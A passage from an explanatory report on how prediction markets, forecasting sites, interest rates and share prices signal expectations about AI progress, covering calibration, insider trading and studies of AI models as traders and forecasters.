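Research on real-money exchanges often finds a favorite–longshot bias, in which unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply and likely events happen more often. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), a study of sports contracts, cites earlier work that found this bias in 300,000 Kalshi contracts from every category. If contracts priced at 10 cents paid off 7% of the time, for example, their buyers would lose 30% of their money on average. However, researchers have found the reverse bias in some baseball and hockey betting.

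Averages across an exchange can also mislead. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, time remaining and trade size, and argues that combining subjects can hide large differences in calibration. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites evidence that calibration changes as settlement approaches. Since most trading on Kalshi is on sport, a good overall record there is weak evidence that its AI contracts are well calibrated.

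Metaculus and Manifold publish their own calibration records. Metaculus looked at AI questions separately in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023) and found that its forecasts had done better than chance. That is a low standard, and the review came before most of the recent progress in AI.

DeFi Rate lists monthly results that can be compared with a few reported prices. *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race* (The Deep View) reports the December 2025 prices, and *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports the October price.

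| Contract | Date of price | Favorite | Winner | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, end of January 2026 | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.001 |
| Best company, end of March 2026 | December 2025 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| Best company, end of June 2026 | December 2025 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| Best company, end of October 2026 | October 13, 2026 | Google, 70% | Google | 0.09 |

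The average is 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Four prices that journalists and websites happened to publish can't show how accurate the exchanges are, and both large errors arose because Anthropic took the lead in February and kept it until September. But the pattern is plausible. Traders did well when they could look at the current leaderboard and badly when they had to predict which company would improve fastest over several months.

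Always predicting that the previous month's winning company would win again would have been right for these contracts in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026. This rule failed in February and October. Traders did better than the rule in October, as they had already moved to Google by the 13th. To test whether they usually do better, researchers would have to record prices at a fixed time before each deadline and compare their Brier scores with the rule's.

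Kalshi has the additional problem that it doesn't list every model, so its listed prices may not cover every possible winner. In July, September and October 2026, all its listed contracts settled as No.

### Metaculus's dates for general AI

Forecasters on Metaculus have been predicting the arrival of general AI for years. A "weakly general" AI must pass the four tests described earlier, while the "first general AI system" must meet a harder standard that includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts based on criteria like these moved from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030. On July 26, 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general system, based on about 1,900.

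The median for the harder question therefore seems to have moved more than two years later while AI was improving quickly. Part of this shift could be due to time passing without AGI arriving. Suppose that in early 2025, forecasters put the median five years away and thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any year if it hadn't arrived already. By July 2026 it still hadn't arrived, so the median would still be five years away, in July 2031, which leaves about 15 months of the shift unexplained.

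Forecasters may have concluded that progress on written tests wasn't carrying over to robots. They may also doubt that anyone will run the required tests promptly. If they had expected even faster progress, they could predict a later date despite fast progress.

New participants can move the median without anyone changing their mind. If five people predict 2028, 2029, 2030, 2034 and 2036, the median is 2030. If two more join and predict 2035 and 2040, it rises to 2034. Metaculus combines full probability distributions rather than single dates, but a change in who takes part can have the same effect. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to follow the same forecasters over time and see which parts of the question they expected to take longest.

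### Thin trading and long shots

A market with little trading may not have a single clear price. Polymarket's page for Anthropic's valuation shows the favorite range with a 66% chance in one place and 68% in another. A Yes contract on that range costs 68.3 cents to buy but brings only 62.7 cents when sold, and the 66% is roughly halfway between the two. Buying one Yes contract on each of the eight outcomes would cost $1.14 altogether, although exactly one of them will pay $1. If read as probabilities, the buying prices would therefore add up to 114% instead of 100%.

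Long shots can stay overpriced here too, because traders earn so little by correcting them. A No contract on a valuation of $2.5 trillion or more costs 99.8 cents, so even a trader who is certain that No is correct can earn only 0.2 cents, and may have to wait until the end of 2027 to collect it.

The wait for a payout can't explain the 12% price of an AI downturn, however. On August 23, a trader who was sure there would be no downturn could have bought No for about 88 cents and made almost 14% in just over four months. At 5% interest, the delay accounts for less than two percentage points of the price. Either traders thought a downturn was possible, or some of them were buying insurance for their AI shares. The contract had drawn $2.9 million, so someone would probably have noticed an easy profit.

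### Traders who want to move the price

Some people care more about influencing a price than profiting from it. An investor in an AI company, for example, might want headlines saying that traders expect its next model to lead. Defenders of prediction markets usually argue that a false price attracts better-informed traders, who can profit by pushing it back. That should work on a contract with millions of dollars of trading, but it is less reliable on one with $38 of trading in a day, where a false price could last long enough for a journalist to quote it.

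A trader can also try to change the result. Someone who holds a contract on Google has a reason to vote for any answer that looks like Gemini's, and a careful voter might get past Arena's filter for unusual voting. Companies can influence the result legitimately by launching a model just before the deadline.

OpenAI and Kalshi also have a business connection. In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds for World Cup matches, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*. Users can't bet through ChatGPT, and the odds concern football, so this isn't evidence of influence on AI contracts. If the companies extended the arrangement to AI, OpenAI would be showing the public a partner's odds on OpenAI's own products.

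### Trading by insiders

Employees of an AI company often know a release date before anyone else. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED, says that OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The company didn't name the person or describe the trades.

The analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events in 60 crypto wallets. In one case, bets totaling more than $309,000 came from 13 new wallets in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. In another, someone opened a wallet after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and made over $16,000 by betting that he would return.

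Suspicious trades aren't proof of insider trading. If 1,000 newcomers each buy a contract that costs 5 cents and has a 5% chance of paying, about 50 will win, and all of them will look well informed. Luck is a poorer explanation for bets made from 13 new wallets within hours of each other, though the owners could have seen a public leak like the one from Codex.

US authorities charged a Google engineer with insider trading after he won more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, also filed a civil complaint. The alleged inside information was Google's search data rather than anything about its AI models, but an engineer who bets on an AI model's confidential launch date could presumably face similar charges.

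OpenAI forbids employees to use private information on outside markets, and The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were rushing to prevent such bets. According to Tech Times, Kalshi reported suspicious trading to the CFTC and strengthened its controls. In that case, an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast was suspended and fined more than $20,000.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information, because it should only make prices more accurate. If an OpenAI employee knows a model will come out tomorrow and buys Yes until the price reaches 95 cents, the public gets a better forecast.

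The cost to other traders can eventually reach the public too. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a fraction m of traders know the outcome while the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer who sells Yes knows that the buyer may be an insider. To break even, he has to charge

(1 + m)/2

and pay only (1 − m)/2 when he buys. If one trader in ten is an insider, he charges 55 cents and pays 45. If four in ten are insiders, he charges 70 and pays 30. An outsider who has studied the question and puts the chance at 60% would trade in the first market but not in the second. If outsiders like her leave, the price may become very accurate on the last day and less accurate for months before that.

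Insiders' trades also tend to come late. The bets on OpenAI's browser came only hours before the launch, and learning about a product slightly earlier has little public value. The company could have provided the same information by publishing the date. On harder questions, such as whether AI will replace engineers by 2030, nobody has inside knowledge, so the market depends on outsiders, and insiders may drive them away.

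Insider trading can also harm people outside the market. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had made long-shot bets, and found 152 suspicious ones in markets on military events. It warns that if speculators can spot an insider's bet as it happens, armies and intelligence agencies can too. A rival AI company could watch for launches the same way. An employee with a large bet might also try to delay a release or rush a safety test. These risks seem large enough to justify banning insider trading, even if the ban makes some prices less accurate just before an announcement.

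### Interest rates and share prices as bets on AI

In theory, interest rates should reflect what investors expect from AI, and far more money depends on them than on any prediction market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already include available information. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer soon or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest in both cases.

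A standard model shows the size of the effect. If people are slightly impatient and have the logarithmic attitude to risk described earlier, the fair price today of a safe, inflation-adjusted dollar in T years is

e^(−ρT) × the average of (consumption today / consumption in T years),

where ρ is the rate of impatience and a future in which everyone is dead counts as zero. With ρ at 1% and ordinary growth of 2% a year, the model gives these interest rates:

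| Expectation for ten years from now | Ten-year rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 3.0% |
| 20% chance that AI has made consumption ten times today's, otherwise ordinary growth | 4.9% |
| 20% chance that AI has killed everyone, otherwise ordinary growth | 5.2% |

Long-term interest rates in early 2023 were much too low for investors to have widely expected either outcome. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, and that anyone who did could profit by betting on higher rates. Such a bet can pay out before any extinction, because it makes money as soon as other investors become worried and bond prices fall.

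*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors either expected less growth than before or gave a lower probability to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But bond prices react to surprises, so yields may have fallen because a release disappointed investors who had expected more. The study also covers few releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks.

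Many other things affect interest rates, so a small change in beliefs about AI is hard to detect. In the model above, a rise of half a percentage point in the ten-year rate would match a new 5.6% chance of the tenfold boom. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move rates by that much. AI companies also borrow to build data centers, which can push rates up even if lenders expect only ordinary profits.

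Some effects of AI could push interest rates down. An engineer who thinks AI will take her job has a reason to save more now, even if she expects the economy to boom. If the gains go mainly to people who own AI companies, average consumption is a poor guide to how much everyone else will value a future dollar. Investors may also be wrong, as expert forecasters have been about several AI benchmarks. Low rates are therefore evidence that most investors don't expect an imminent transformation, and weaker evidence that it won't happen.

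Share prices are no easier to interpret. In a simple model, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate of dividends. With the attitude to risk used above, faster growth for the whole economy raises the interest rate by the same amount, so the difference stays at 1% and shares cost 100 times their dividends whether growth is 2% or 30%. A high price for the whole stock market would then be no evidence about expected growth.

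A company's shares can rise if investors expect it to capture more of the profits, and they can stay low during rapid progress if competition passes the benefits on to customers. Sarma and colleagues count capital spending as another useful signal because companies are risking their own money. But a company may build data centers mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it isn't confident that AGI is near.

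### AI systems as traders

AI systems now trade on these exchanges, with mixed results so far. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between January and March 2026. The models lost between 16% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they started a month later and could choose their own markets, they lost 1.1% on average. Every 15 to 45 minutes, the models decided whether to trade. They used orders that filled immediately, so they paid the gap between buying and selling prices on each trade. A trader who buys at 52 cents and immediately sells may get back only 48 cents, a loss of nearly 8%. Poor returns therefore don't prove that the models' forecasts were bad.

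Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, had six models forecast 3,000 settled Polymarket questions from their wording, without trading or internet access. On questions that settled after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from giving every question the same average probability. Newer models with access to the news would probably do better, and the study didn't compare the models with market prices. But the models tended to make errors on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.62 between their squared errors. If the errors themselves were correlated that strongly, averaging 100 models would reduce the error only about as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones. AI traders can correct an obvious mistake within minutes, at any hour and for very small profits, which should help most on neglected contracts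 and long shots. But as their share of trading grows, a price that seems to combine thousands of people's judgments may mostly reflect the forecasts of a few similar models, which would be forecasting their own successors on contracts about AI progress.
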